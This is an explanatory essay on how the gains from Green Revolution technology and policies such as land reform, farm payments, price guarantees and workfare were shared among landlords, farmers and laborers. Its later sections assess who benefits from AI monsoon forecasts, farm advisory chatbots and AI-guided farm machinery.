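Cheap seed and hired machines helped small farmers grow more, but they didn't stop landlords from raising rents, and laborers had no crops of their own. Governments tried to reach tenants and laborers with land reform, farm payments, guaranteed prices and public jobs. Some of these policies spread the gains, though usually to fewer people than governments had promised, and one caused many poor farmers to lose their farms.

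### Land reform in the Philippines

Philippine landlords lost much of their power to raise rents after 1972, when President Ferdinand Marcos, ruling under martial law, began a land reform for tenant farmers. *Globalization and Rural Poverty* (Hayami, 2006) describes the results in a Laguna rice village that researchers surveyed repeatedly from 1966 to 1997.

In 1966 sharecroppers farmed nearly two-thirds of the village's rice land. They split the costs and the harvest equally with their landlords, whose rent came to about 40 percent of the crop. The reform replaced this with a fixed rent of 25 percent of what was then a normal harvest. On the larger estates, tenants could then buy the land in installments about equal to this rent.

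Tenants owed a fixed weight of rice, so the rent didn't rise with yields. A tenant whose normal harvest was 2.4 tons per hectare owed 0.6 tons per hectare. When the harvest reached 5 tons, he still owed 0.6 tons, or 12 percent of the crop, instead of the 2 tons he would have owed under the old arrangement. The table shows, in rounded figures, how the income from a hectare of rice was divided.

| | 1966 | 1982 | 1995 |
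|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Farmers | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Hired laborers | 23% | 24% | 35% |
| Total income (kg of rice) | 1,740 | 2,920 | 3,250 |

These figures exaggerate how much farmers gained, because the inflation-adjusted price of rice fell from about 20 pesos a kilogram to about 7. A farmer's real income per hectare barely changed, from roughly 11,500 pesos in 1966 to 12,000 in 1995. If he had still received his 1966 share, he would have earned about 7,500 in 1995. The reform mostly protected tenants from a large loss, which landowners bore instead.

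The reform gave no land to laborers without a tenancy, and it took away their chance to rent any. Before 1972, a young couple would typically work for wages, save a little and become sharecroppers on a small plot. Under the new law, a farmer who sublet his land could lose it to the subtenant, so farmers sublet only to relatives and close friends. Inequality in farmed land, as measured by the Gini index, rose from 0.54 in 1966 to 0.89 in 1995, although rapid population growth also contributed.

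Laborers got more work because farmers whose incomes had held up used less family labor. Hired work rose from 44 days per hectare in 1966 to 61 in 1995, even though total labor fell. Hayami says that laborers' real income per person grew by 13 percent in about two decades, but the incomes in his chart imply more than 20 percent. Either way, laborers fell further behind the farmers. The share of villagers in poverty dropped from 68 to 56 percent, which he attributes mainly to new jobs outside farming.

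This was one village near the institute that bred the rice, and there was no similar village without the reform to compare it with. *Green Revolution, Land Reform, and Household Income Distribution in the Philippines* (Otsuka, Cordova and David, 1992) examined the seeds and the reform together across several villages. In an earlier study of five rice villages, Otsuka found that large amounts of income passed from landlords to tenants only where yields had grown a lot. This makes sense, since a fixed rent is worth little more than an ordinary one if the harvest never grows.

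Landlords also found ways around the law. *Land Reform and Changes in Land Ownership Concentration* (Ballesteros and dela Cruz, 2006) traced ownership in two rice villages and found that the reform had broken up the huge estates, but landlords had kept a good deal of land in their families through transfers that looked legal.

### What India's land laws did

India's constitution left land reform to the states, which passed four main kinds of law. Some protected tenants. Others abolished the intermediaries, often large landlords called zamindars, who had collected rent from peasants and paid land tax to the British. Ceiling laws limited how much land a family could own, so that the state could give the surplus to the landless. Consolidation laws let a farmer exchange scattered plots for a single one.

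In *Land Reform, Poverty Reduction, and Growth* (2000), Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess counted the land reform laws that each of 16 Indian states had passed between 1958 and 1992, and compared these counts with poverty and farm output four years later. They found that states with more laws had reduced poverty faster. In *Land reform and agricultural productivity in India* (2007), Ghatak and Roy repeated the analysis of yields using data on crops alone, because the original measure of farm output had included livestock.

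| Type of law | Poverty, Besley and Burgess | Yields, Besley and Burgess | Crop yields, Ghatak and Roy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant protection | Fell | Fell | No clear change |
| Abolition of intermediaries | Fell | No clear change | No clear change |
| Land ceilings | No clear change | No clear change | Fell |
| Consolidation | Fell | Rose | Fell, but not for rice |

The yield findings are fragile, since the change of data reversed several of them. Some are also too large to believe. Ghatak and Roy found that each ceiling law was associated with about 9 percent lower yields, but officials had declared only 1.7 percent of farmland surplus and handed out about 1 percent. Ghatak and Roy suggest that the laws lowered yields by leaving farms too small and scattered. Many owners did register land under relatives' names to get around the ceilings, but this needn't have changed how anyone farmed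 it. In Punjab, each law was associated with about 40 percent higher rice yields, presumably because new seeds and wells arrived there in the same years.

The poverty results are more plausible, because a tenant can pay less rent without growing any more rice. But they depend on counts of the laws states passed, and many states barely enforced theirs. A left-wing state government might also pass land laws and help the poor in other ways. Besley and Burgess tried to allow for this by using only the variation in laws that came from which parties had held power, but parties also affect policies other than land law.

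A law that protects tenants can also lead landlords to evict them before it takes effect. Excluding West Bengal, which enforced its law, Ghatak and Roy found that each tenancy law raised the Gini index for farmed land by about 0.01, while the Gini for owned land didn't change. This is what we'd expect if landlords were taking back land to farm with hired workers. The estimate uses only 42 observations and leaves out households with no land, so it doesn't count tenants who lost all their land.

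### Registering sharecroppers in West Bengal

A left-wing coalition came to power in West Bengal in 1977 and began registering sharecroppers the next year, in a campaign called Operation Barga. Registered tenants could farm their land for life and pass the tenancy on to their children, as long as they paid the landlord at least a quarter of the crop.

This might raise yields because a sharecropper who gives up half his harvest has less reason to work hard. If another day of weeding would add 8 kilograms of rice, and he needs at least 5 to make the work worthwhile, he won't do it for a half share, which gives him 4, but he will for a three-quarters share, which gives him 6. Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak (2002), in *Empowerment and Efficiency*, compared districts that registered tenants at different speeds, and West Bengal with Bangladesh. They concluded that the campaign had raised rice yields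 by almost 20 percent.

In *Evaluating Efficiency Gains from Tenancy Reform Targeting a Heterogeneous Group of Sharecroppers*, Kurosaki, Parinduri and Paul (2016) point out that only about a fifth of the land was under sharecropping, so yields on that land would have had to double for the original estimate to hold. They compared each West Bengal district with a weighted mix of districts in other states that had resembled it from 1967 to 1977, and found almost no effect on productivity. A farm-level study by Bardhan and Mookherjee puts the effect at about a quarter of the original estimate. They think cheaper irrigation and other local programs account for much of the gain that others had credited to tenancy reform.

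The campaign therefore probably had little effect on yields. Still, a sharecropper whose share rises from half to three-quarters earns up to 50 percent more from the same harvest, so the campaign could help registered tenants a lot even if it produced no extra rice.

Tenant registration did less for people with no tenancy to register. West Bengal also gave poor people title to 6.7 percent of its farmland by the early 1990s, against a national average of 1.35 percent. Bardhan and colleagues found in their 2010 draft that these titles had reduced landlessness and inequality, while tenant registration had no clear effect on either. In the version they published in 2014, they found that registration did reduce land inequality, by influencing how families divided and sold land. By 1975, before the left-wing coalition took office, the state had given 815,000 families an average of 0.7 acres each,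 often of poor land.

Japan transferred far more land. After the Second World War, the Allied occupation made the government buy land from landlords and sell it to their tenants. *Tillers of Prosperity* (Kitamura, 2022) finds that the new owners used more cheap farm machines once these became available and relied less on family labor. More of their children moved to the cities, and farm incomes rose. It helped that Japanese factories were hiring when the children left.

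### How American farm payments cost tenants their farms

In 1933, under the Agricultural Adjustment Act (AAA), the US government began paying farmers to plant less in order to raise crop prices. In the cotton South, the checks went mostly to landowners, even though sharecroppers grew much of the cotton.

Under the 1934–35 cotton contract, the government paid roughly 4.5 cents for each pound not grown. A landlord with sharecroppers kept about 4 cents and passed on half a cent. If a sharecropper's family stopped planting 8 acres that used to yield 200 pounds each, and cotton sold for 10 cents a pound, the family lost its half of a $160 crop, or $80, and received $8. The landlord also lost $80 but received $64. Higher cotton prices made up for some of the loss on both sides, but more for the landlord, who had a share in every family's crop.

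A landlord who dismissed the family and hired day labor could keep all of the $72 and the crop. Whatley argues that the payments made the right to land more valuable without giving tenants a secure share of that value. The contracts required landlords to keep their tenants, but local committees of landowners usually oversaw the contracts.

Depew, Fishback and Rhode found in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* that the New Deal cotton program played a significant part in displacing Black and white sharecroppers. It also displaced Black managing tenants, who ran their own farms and were entitled to a larger part of the payment, so removing them saved a landlord more. They found no such effect for white managing tenants, probably because white tenants had a much better chance than Black tenants of getting a Southern court or committee to hear a complaint.

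Other work by Fishback and co-authors found that counties that received more AAA money didn't have noticeably higher retail sales, and that more people moved away from them. Relief spending and public works did raise sales. Relief money went to unemployed people who would spend it in local shops, but crop payments could also pay for tractors that replaced farm workers.

### Who sells at India's guaranteed prices

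In 1965 India set up one agency to recommend minimum prices for crops and another, the Food Corporation of India, to buy and store grain. The government wanted farmers to invest in the new seeds without fearing that a good harvest would make prices collapse.

In the earlier example, a seed cut costs by 20 percent in a market worth $100 million. The price fell by 12 percent, and farmers kept about $8.2 million of the gain. If the government instead buys grain at the old price, farmers keep about $21.2 million. They also grow 12 percent more grain than buyers want at that price, so the government must buy the surplus for about $12 million. Consumers gain nothing unless the government sells the grain cheaply. India does this through ration shops, so some of the benefit reaches poor families.

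A price guarantee helps farmers in proportion to how much they sell. A family that sells 20 tons gets ten times as much help as one that sells 2 tons, and a family that buys rice gets none. It also helps only where an agency buys the crop. The agencies concentrated on Punjab and Haryana, which had large surpluses and good markets, while many farmers in eastern India sold to private traders for less.

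A government committee led by Shanta Kumar, a former food minister, reported in 2015 that about 6 percent of India's farmers had sold wheat or rice to an official agency in 2012–13. Among farmers who sold either crop, about one in seven sold to an agency. The policy reached somewhat more farmers than this, because large official purchases can also raise the price that traders pay. But the direct benefit went mainly to farmers in the regions that had already gained most from the Green Revolution's seeds.

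### Workfare that raised private wages

Land reform and price guarantees left out people who lived by wages. India's employment guarantee is meant for them, and promises rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Brownstone's simulation suggested that workfare would do little for women who lose transplanting work, but a larger trial was more encouraging.

Between 2010 and 2012, the government of Andhra Pradesh, which then included Telangana, introduced fingerprint-based payment cards in a public employment program to pay workers faster and reduce theft by officials. Researchers randomized the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 20 million people, received the cards. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, report that the change raised the earnings of households in the program by 14 percent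 and cut poverty by 26 percent.

Only 14 percent of the extra income came from the program itself. The rest came mainly from private employers, who paid more and hired more. Higher wages would normally reduce hiring, so the increase in jobs needs explaining.

Muralidharan and his colleagues think that employers had been holding wages down. Suppose a landowner hires ten workers at 100 rupees a day and would have to pay everyone 110 to attract an eleventh. Hiring the eleventh would add 210 rupees to his daily wage bill, 110 for the new worker and 10 more for each of the others. If the new worker would produce 150 rupees' worth of crops a day, the landowner won't hire him. But if reliable workfare pays 110, the landowner has to pay 110 to keep the first ten anyway. The eleventh then costs only 110, so the landowner hires him.

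The evidence fits this explanation. The lowest wage workers would accept rose, the returns to land fell, and employment grew most in villages where a few people owned most of the land. In a 2017 draft, Muralidharan and colleagues also reported that non-farm businesses and jobs grew quickly despite the higher wages, perhaps because laborers had more to spend locally.

The trial was large enough to detect effects on whole labor markets, which most trials can't do. It measured the effect of running workfare better rather than introducing it, so it doesn't show what a badly run program is worth. It also measured private wages in June, one of the program's busiest months, while Brownstone's transplanters lost pay in weeks when the program often has no work to offer. Landowners paid for part of the workers' gain, which gives them a reason to oppose such programs or to want them closed at harvest.

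Researchers found a similar effect in Addis Ababa, where Ethiopia's government chose at random which neighborhoods would get a public works program first. Franklin, Imbert and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium*, estimate that private wages would rise by 18.6 percent once the program covered the whole city, though this figure comes from a model of commuting.

However, public jobs don't seem to give people better careers. According to *Public works programs and labor market outcomes* (2024), a review by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, participants usually earn more at first but are no more likely to have better work several years later, though they often still have more savings and assets. Workfare raises wages by giving people an alternative, so the effect probably lasts only as long as the program does.

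### Schooling and the new seeds

Traditional farming changed slowly, and a son could learn it from his father. With the new seeds, farmers had to work out how much fertilizer to use and when to water, and the best choices changed with each new variety. In *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments* (1996), Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig used a national survey that followed rural Indian households from the late 1960s to the early 1980s to test whether the new seeds had made education more valuable.

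Researchers found that farmers with primary schooling earned more than those without, and that the gap widened most where the new seeds raised yields fastest. Parents in those places also sent more children to school, and their greater wealth, changes in wages and newly built schools did not fully explain the increase.

The extra return to schooling came from managing a farm, so it went to families who had one. Being able to read a fertilizer label does little for a laborer who weeds where the farmer tells him to. In a 2004 follow-up, Foster and Rosenzweig found that the prospect of higher yields raised schooling among landowners' children but lowered it among landless children. They attribute the drop to landless children taking over farm work that the landowners' children had left.

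The same gap opened in Hayami's Philippine village. In 1966, men in farming and laboring families alike averaged a little over three years of school. By 1997 the average was 10.7 years in large farmers' families, 9.5 in small farmers' and 5.9 in laborers'. In the five villages they followed, Estudillo and colleagues also found that former sharecroppers had used their new wealth to educate their children.

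Those children then got the best jobs outside farming. Near Manila, permanent factory work went mostly to farmers' children who had gone beyond primary school, while laborers found casual work in construction and transport. By 1998, non-farm income in the five villages was divided much less equally than farm income, and overall inequality had risen. School places alone therefore didn't spread the gains to laborers, whose families also needed to be able to manage without a child's wages.

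### Banditry and the ballot box

Hayami and Ruttan saw the extra income from new seeds as a powerful reason for people to demand new institutions, such as better tenancy rules. But people can also fight over that income or use it to win elections.

The political scientist Aditya Dasgupta studied both possibilities in India. He found that HYVs increased banditry (dacoity, which Indian law defines as robbery by a gang of five or more), mainly in districts where the British had collected land tax through landlords. One likely reason is that bigger harvests were more worth stealing and belonged to fewer people in those districts, while elsewhere more families had a share and so had something to lose. But former landlord districts also differ from others in their schools, police and politics, so land may not be the whole explanation.

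In *Technological Change and Political Turnover* (2018), Dasgupta showed that the seeds also weakened the Congress party, which had governed India since independence. After the seeds arrived, farmers' parties gained more votes in districts whose land suited the new crops than in other districts. He argues that this happened because commercial farmers now had more to gain from policies on prices and fertilizer, and more money to organize with. Congress had already lost several states in 1967, when the seeds had hardly spread, so they can't have started its decline, but they seem to have sped it up. Charan Singh, who left Congress in 1967 and built a farmers' party, was briefly prime minister in 1979–80.

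English farm laborers in 1830 had no such option, because they couldn't vote. For generations they had spent the winter threshing grain by hand, and the threshing machine took that work away. That August, laborers in Kent began to smash the machines, and within months riots had spread across southern England. People called them the Captain Swing riots, after the name on threatening letters sent to farmers.

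Historians had also blamed bad harvests, poor relief and the enclosure of common land. To separate the effect of the machines from these causes, Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farm sales, which listed threshing machines, to map where farmers had used them. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020) they report that parishes with machines had more riots. Because farmers might have bought machines where labor relations were already bad, Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Heavy soils suit wheat, the crop for which the machines worked best, and parishes with more heavy soil had both more machines and more riots. There was less rioting where laborers could find other work nearby, and more where enclosure had already made them poor.

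The authorities hanged 19 rioters and sent almost 500 to Australia. But many farmers were slow to replace their machines, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the riots the most successful machine-breaking of the century. Most farm laborers didn't get the vote until 1884.

### How the winners kept their subsidies

Indian farmers who had done well from the new seeds used their votes to protect their subsidies. In 1991, during a financial crisis, the finance minister announced a 40 percent increase in fertilizer prices. After protests, including from within his own party, he reduced it to 30 percent and exempted small farmers. In 1997 Punjab made electricity for farm wells free. Free electricity is worth most to farmers with the most pumps and land, and it gives all farmers with wells a reason to keep pumping as the water table falls.

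Subsidies like these are hard to remove partly because they raise the price of land. If a price guarantee adds 5,000 rupees a year to what a hectare earns, and investors expect a 5 percent return, the hectare sells for 100,000 rupees more. Whoever owns the land when the guarantee is introduced gets that gain. Later buyers pay the higher price and earn only an ordinary return, but they would lose 100,000 rupees per hectare if the government withdrew the guarantee, so they will fight to keep it.

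In September 2020, India's parliament passed three laws that allowed more private trade in crops outside the state-regulated markets. The government said farmers would get more choice of buyers. Farmers from Punjab and Haryana, who relied most on government purchases, feared the laws were the first step toward ending those purchases. Tens of thousands of them camped on the roads into Delhi for about a year, and parliament repealed the laws in November 2021.

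## Who gains from AI in farming so far?

Some AI gives farmers information, such as when the rains will start or which disease their potatoes have. Other AI runs machines that steer, weed or pick. The gains from these two kinds of AI will probably be distributed differently, much as they were with seeds and tractors. A farmer with better information may grow more on the same land and still need as many workers, while a farmer with a weeding robot needs fewer. The distinction isn't strict, though, because advice can also show farmers how to hire fewer people.

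### How India's monsoon forecasts were built

Farmers who depend on rain have to guess when the monsoon will really begin. If they sow after a first burst of rain and a dry spell follows, the seedlings die and they have to buy seed again. If they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season. Until 2025 the Indian government's long-range forecast covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the country's southern tip, which is a poor predictor of when rain will reach the rest of the country.

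*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI weather models and one conventional physics-based model with Indian rain-gauge records. In forecasts of the monsoon's start in central India up to 15 days ahead, most of the models had errors about two days smaller than the historical average did. For longer forecasts, most were about as good as the average or worse. No model was best everywhere. The team chose two that are free to use, Google's NeuralGCM and the AIFS model from Europe's joint weather center.

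In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) combined the two with 124 years of rainfall records. They reasoned that a forecast is useful only if it improves on what a farmer already knows, including whether the rains have started. In one area, the records across all years give a 9 percent chance that the rains will start in the week after June 26. If steady rain hasn't come by June 26, the years in which it started earlier can be excluded, and the chance rises to 42 percent.

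More than a week ahead, the AI models alone didn't reliably beat this simple calculation, but the combined forecast did. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast was about 15 percent better on a standard accuracy score one week ahead, and its advantage shrank at longer range but lasted out to four weeks.

The 2025 monsoon was a hard test for forecasts. It reached the mainland on May 24, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, while many people expected early rain everywhere. Aitken and colleagues point out that their model was about as accurate in 2025 as in a normal year. It looked especially good because the historical average was such a poor predictor that year.

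The forecasts also came too late for some farmers. They covered 28 areas, each about 200 kilometers across. In seven, the rains that matter for planting had started before any forecast went out, and in five more, one message went out one to three days after the rains began. Aitken and colleagues exclude these late messages from the accuracy scores, which is a fair way to judge the model but makes the program look more useful to farmers than it was.

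Arun Shanker, a plant physiologist at an Indian dryland farming institute, said in *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025) that the messages should also cover soil moisture and heat, because farmers who sow too early on a wrong forecast lose their seedlings and have to sow again.

### How much did 38 million farmers gain?

The agriculture ministry texted the forecasts free to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states and five languages. Government call centers then phoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Of those farmers, 31 to 52 percent said they had adjusted their planting, mostly by changing when they prepared the land and sowed, according to a minister's reply to parliament in IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*.

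The minister's figures don't measure what the forecasts did. They come without a sample size, and there was no comparison group. Farmers adjust their plans every year as the weather changes, and those who get a call from the government about its own text message may be inclined to say it helped.

Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who co-directs the group that evaluated the models, made the boldest claim about farmers' financial gains. He said in a University of Chicago announcement that the program was "likely generating more than $100 for farmers" for each dollar the government spent. This figure is a projection, and Kremer sits on the board of Precision Development, the nonprofit that led the design of the messages.

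Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) puts the full cost of the program at about 2.7 cents per farmer, so the projected hundredfold return means an average gain of only $2.70, or roughly $100 million in all. The program would reach that average if a little over half of the recipients gained $5 each, or if one in ten gained $27. Four randomized trials of weather forecasts found average gains of between $5 and $141 per farmer, so the projection is believable, though nobody has yet measured the actual gain.

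The forecasts were cheap partly because they used open models and a list of phone numbers the government already had. The Innovation Commission argues that governments should give forecasts away, since serving one more user costs almost nothing and farmers pass the information on to neighbors anyway. The same argument supports free public wheat seed.

India continued the program in 2026 under its own weather service. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that the new system covers 3,196 blocks, or subdistricts, in 15 states and one federal territory, mostly in rain-fed farming areas. But better forecasts don't replace irrigation, and that summer's monsoon was late. In July, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) described smallholders still constrained by limited irrigation and weak local advice.

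### What the earlier trials found

The best evidence on what farmers do with a monsoon forecast comes from a 2022 trial in Telangana, reported in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025). Farmers in 100 villages received a forecast about 40 days before the rains, farmers in another 100 received none, and farmers in 50 more were offered insurance instead. The forecast came from Germany's Potsdam Institute, so the trial tested the value of a good forecast rather than India's 2025 system.

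The forecast was for an average year, so it was good news for some farmers and bad news for others. The table uses figures from J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* to compare their responses with those of similar farmers who got no forecast.

| What the farmer had expected | Land farmed | Crops |
|---|---|---|
| Late rains | +21% | 36% more likely to grow a cash crop |
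| Average rains | No change | No change |
| Early rains | −22% | 31% less likely to add a new crop |

Families in forecast villages ate about 7 percent more food, measured by value, than the comparison group, whose food was worth $13.22 per person over 30 days. The gain was about 93 cents per person a month.

The effect on farm profits is unclear because floods hit many of the villages in July. Among farmers who escaped the floods, those who expanded seem to have earned about $493 more and those who cut back about $341 less, but both figures are very uncertain. If they are right, the forecast cost the second group money that year. Those farmers had planned for a better season than the forecast predicted, and they would have done well if they had kept to their plans. Some put more effort into side businesses, but that made up for only part of the loss.

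Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast should be judged by whether farmers change their decisions, not by profits in a single year. A cautious farmer may sensibly give up some income to avoid a disaster that doesn't happen, and people who understand a sound forecast presumably act on it only when it helps. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a forecast has value, but it can't show how much value it has or who gets it.

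The Innovation Commission counts six rigorous trials of forecasts for farmers, and in five of them farmers changed what they did. The exception was in Maharashtra, where farmers got up to a hundred messages a month about weather, prices and crops, and may have stopped noticing the forecasts.

Some of the measured gains may have come at workers' expense. In Colombia, farmers who received weather and price texts spent about $103 less on labor, though that estimate is imprecise. In Benin, farmers' labor costs fell while their yields rose. The Commission counts these savings as benefits, but if the farmers were hiring fewer people, some of the savings were wages that workers lost.

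Trials in a few hundred villages also can't show what happens to crop prices when tens of millions of farmers plan better. If bigger harvests push prices down, farmers who didn't get the forecast will face lower prices without having more to sell, like the non-adopters on Cochrane's treadmill. Word of mouth should reduce this harm, since farmers in Pakistan whose neighbors got forecasts also adjusted their work.

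### Advice from a chatbot

Public extension services, which teach farmers new methods, have far too few advisers. Kenya has about one for every 1,000 farmers. Several organizations now offer AI chatbots to help fill the gap, and *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes how five of them work in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

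A bean farmer in Kenya can phone and ask in Swahili when to plant. Software turns her speech into text, translates it into English, checks the weather forecast and searches a library of approved farm guidance. A language model writes an answer from these, and the software translates it and reads it back to her in about five to eight seconds.

The library is meant to keep the model from generating false information. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) lists wrong pesticide doses and planting times among the dangers. Such mistakes would hurt families with no savings the most.

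Users seem to like the services. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) is a phone survey of 450 Kenyans who had used Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the nonprofit Digital Green. Of these users, 96 percent said it had improved their farming. About two-thirds of those who remembered their last question said they had acted on the answer. When the interviewers compared those actions with the chatbot's advice, about half matched it at least partly.

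The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these farmers harvested or earned more than they would have without the app. People who try a new app and keep using it are also likely to be keen farmers already. These farmers weren't typical, since 51 percent had been to a university, polytechnic or similar institution and 72 percent were men.

The evidence is better for phone-based advice, an older and simpler service. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomly assigned 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India to receive the advice or not. It raised yields modestly on average. In places hit by certain kinds of bad weather, it increased harvests by up to 9 percent and made severe crop losses up to 21 percent less common. The Innovation Commission estimates an average profit gain of $4.50 to $13 per farmer, for a service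 that cost less than 20 cents a farmer each year once it had 5 million users. Chatbots could do better because farmers can ask their own questions, but that is still a guess.

Three randomized trials of chatbots are under way, and none has published results.

| Country | Villages | What the trial compares | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 600 | Farmer.Chat, a motivational video, both, or neither | March 2027 |
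| Ethiopia | 317 | Training advisers to use Farmer.Chat, also signing up farmers, or neither | January 2028 |
| Nigeria | 240 | Chatbots with and without information on risk | December 2027 |

The Kenyan trial described in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) should provide the most evidence on whether a chatbot helps the farmers who get it. The Nigerian trial in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) gives every group a chatbot, so its results won't show whether having one is better than having none.

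The Ethiopian trial may miss a modest benefit. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), it can reliably detect only rises in farm revenue of about 21 percent or more. If chatbots raise revenue by 5 or 10 percent, the researchers could easily find no clear effect, and people might wrongly conclude that the chatbots don't work.

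### Who misses out on free information

Any working phone can receive a text message, but Farmer.Chat needs a smartphone and a data plan. In Kenya, 50 percent of men and 42 percent of women have access to a smartphone, according to phone industry figures cited by 60 Decibels. Some users complained that they couldn't ask anything once their data ran out. Several of the services that Collis and colleagues describe also work as ordinary phone calls, which helps people without data, though not those without a signal or a way to charge a phone.

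Reading is another barrier. In the Farmer.Chat survey, 80 percent of users named typed search among the most useful features and only 19 percent named voice. That probably reflects who was using the app, since Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that voice matters most to farmers with less schooling. Training can bring more people in. Among women, 42 percent had heard of Farmer.Chat through a training session, compared with 15 percent of men, and women rated it more highly.

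Even farmers who get good advice may not be able to follow it. In a survey of more than 800 users of the five services, half of those who hadn't acted on the advice blamed a lack of money or of the right seed or fertilizer. The Green Revolution's free seed ran into the same problem. Tenants and laborers in India face a further problem. The government's new digital register of farmers relies heavily on land records, so it can easily leave out sharecroppers whose names aren't on the deed.

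### Driverless tractors, smart sprayers and picking robots

Manufacturers have sold AI-guided machines mainly to large farms in rich countries, and much of what is known about the savings comes from the manufacturers. Deere, the biggest American maker of farm machinery, sells a sprayer with cameras along its boom and software that opens a nozzle only where it detects a weed. Deere says its customers used the sprayer on more than a million acres in 2024 and cut their herbicide use by 59 percent on average.

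On a corn farm, this saves chemicals more than labor, so it harms few workers. In vegetable fields, where crews hoe by hand, a camera-guided weeder replaces workers.

Either way, whether the cameras are worth buying depends on a farm's acreage. Suppose they cost $10,000 a year to own and save $15 of herbicide an acre, and the maker charges $4 an acre for the software. The farmer then keeps $11 an acre and breaks even at about 900 acres. A farm of 3,000 acres would gain $23,000 a year, while one of 400 acres would lose $5,600. Small farms could instead hire a contractor who owns the machine, as many Asian farmers hire tractors.

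Driverless tractors could instead favor small farms. A driver who costs $30 an hour adds $10 an acre on a small tractor that covers 3 acres an hour, but only $1 an acre on a huge one that covers 30. Much of the advantage of big machines comes from spreading the driver's pay over more land, so removing the driver helps small tractors more. The gain disappears if safety rules require someone to watch each machine in person. Small farmers would also gain little if manufacturers put the technology only in their largest tractors, which is where Deere started with the driverless model it unveiled in 2022.

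Fruit picking has been much harder to automate. A robot has to find a ripe berry among the leaves and pick it without bruising it, as quickly and cheaply as a person can. Abundant Robotics, a California company whose machine sucked apples off the tree, closed in 2021, and people still pick most fresh fruit by hand.

Tighter immigration enforcement since 2025 has given American growers a new reason to want such robots. Most fruit growers have no suitable machine to buy, just as lettuce growers had none when the braceros left. Unlike growers in 1965, however, they can still bring in foreign workers legally through the H-2A visa for seasonal farm work, which has no annual limit. The government approved about 385,000 H-2A jobs in fiscal 2024, up from about 48,000 in 2005.

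In October 2025 the Labor Department also changed how it sets the minimum pay for these workers, lowering it for many of them. The department argued that the loss of unauthorized workers was threatening food production. Fewer people are now competing for the jobs, but the rules hold down what workers can earn. Cheaper labor also makes robots less worthwhile to buy. For now, the best measurements of how farm machines affect hired workers' pay come from plastic drum seeders in Telangana rather than robots.

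### Software, data and the right to repair

A tractor maker used to earn its money when it sold the tractor, plus some from parts. A company that controls the software can keep charging after the sale. If the sprayer's maker raised its fee from $4 an acre to $10, the 3,000-acre farm's gain would fall from $23,000 to $5,000, but the farmer would still be slightly better off paying. Like a landowner, a software company can collect the remaining gain if farmers can't easily switch to a rival.

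Farm data can make switching harder. Modern harvesters record the yield of each small patch of a field and send it to an online service, often the manufacturer's. One farm's records are worth little to anyone else, but records from thousands of farms let a company train better models and sell better advice. They may also help it sell other products. Monsanto, a seed company, paid about $930 million in 2013 for Climate Corporation, a farm data business, and a seed company that gives advice has a reason to recommend its own seed.

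In 2014, American farm groups and companies agreed on voluntary principles under which farmers own the data from their fields, but a farmer's rights still depend mostly on the contract. European farmers have stronger rights. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of connected machines, including tractors, get the data the machines produce and pass it to another company. That should make it harder for a manufacturer to keep raising its fees.

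Farmers can also depend on manufacturers for repairs. When a sensor fails and the software shuts down a combine, the farmer may need the manufacturer's diagnostic program to restart it. Since 2015 American copyright rules have allowed owners to break software locks to repair their own tractors, but the rules don't require manufacturers to provide the tools. In January 2023 Deere promised the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farmers' lobby, that it would make tools available, and the Farm Bureau agreed not to support right-to-repair laws. Colorado passed one anyway, and since January 2024 it has required manufacturers to provide parts, tools and software to farmers and independent mechanics.

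The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, sued Deere in January 2025 together with Illinois and Minnesota. They accused the company of raising farmers' costs by keeping its full repair software for its own dealers. Deere denied breaking the law. In June 2025 a federal judge refused to end the case early, and the next month Deere launched a repair program for owners at $195 a year per machine.

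The delay matters more than the fee. A large farm with three combines can keep harvesting with two while it waits for the dealer to service the third, but a farmer with only one combine has to stop, even with rain on the way.

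## How far does the comparison hold for AI outside farming?

Most people who use AI at work do so in offices, where they produce reports, contracts or software rather than grain. Who gained from new seeds and tractors depended on a few conditions, such as how much more grain buyers wanted and whether factories were hiring. Only some of these conditions hold for AI, so the farm record is a better guide to some of its effects than to others.

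### Do people buy more when the work gets cheaper?

Farm workers lost out to machines partly because people don't eat much more bread when it gets cheaper. In the earlier example, a machine that removed 10 percent of the labor from each ton of grain raised sales by only 1.6 percent. Demand for some of what AI helps to produce probably responds more to price. A company that has put off ordering new software because of the cost may order it when the price drops, although people won't file more tax returns because accountants have become cheaper.

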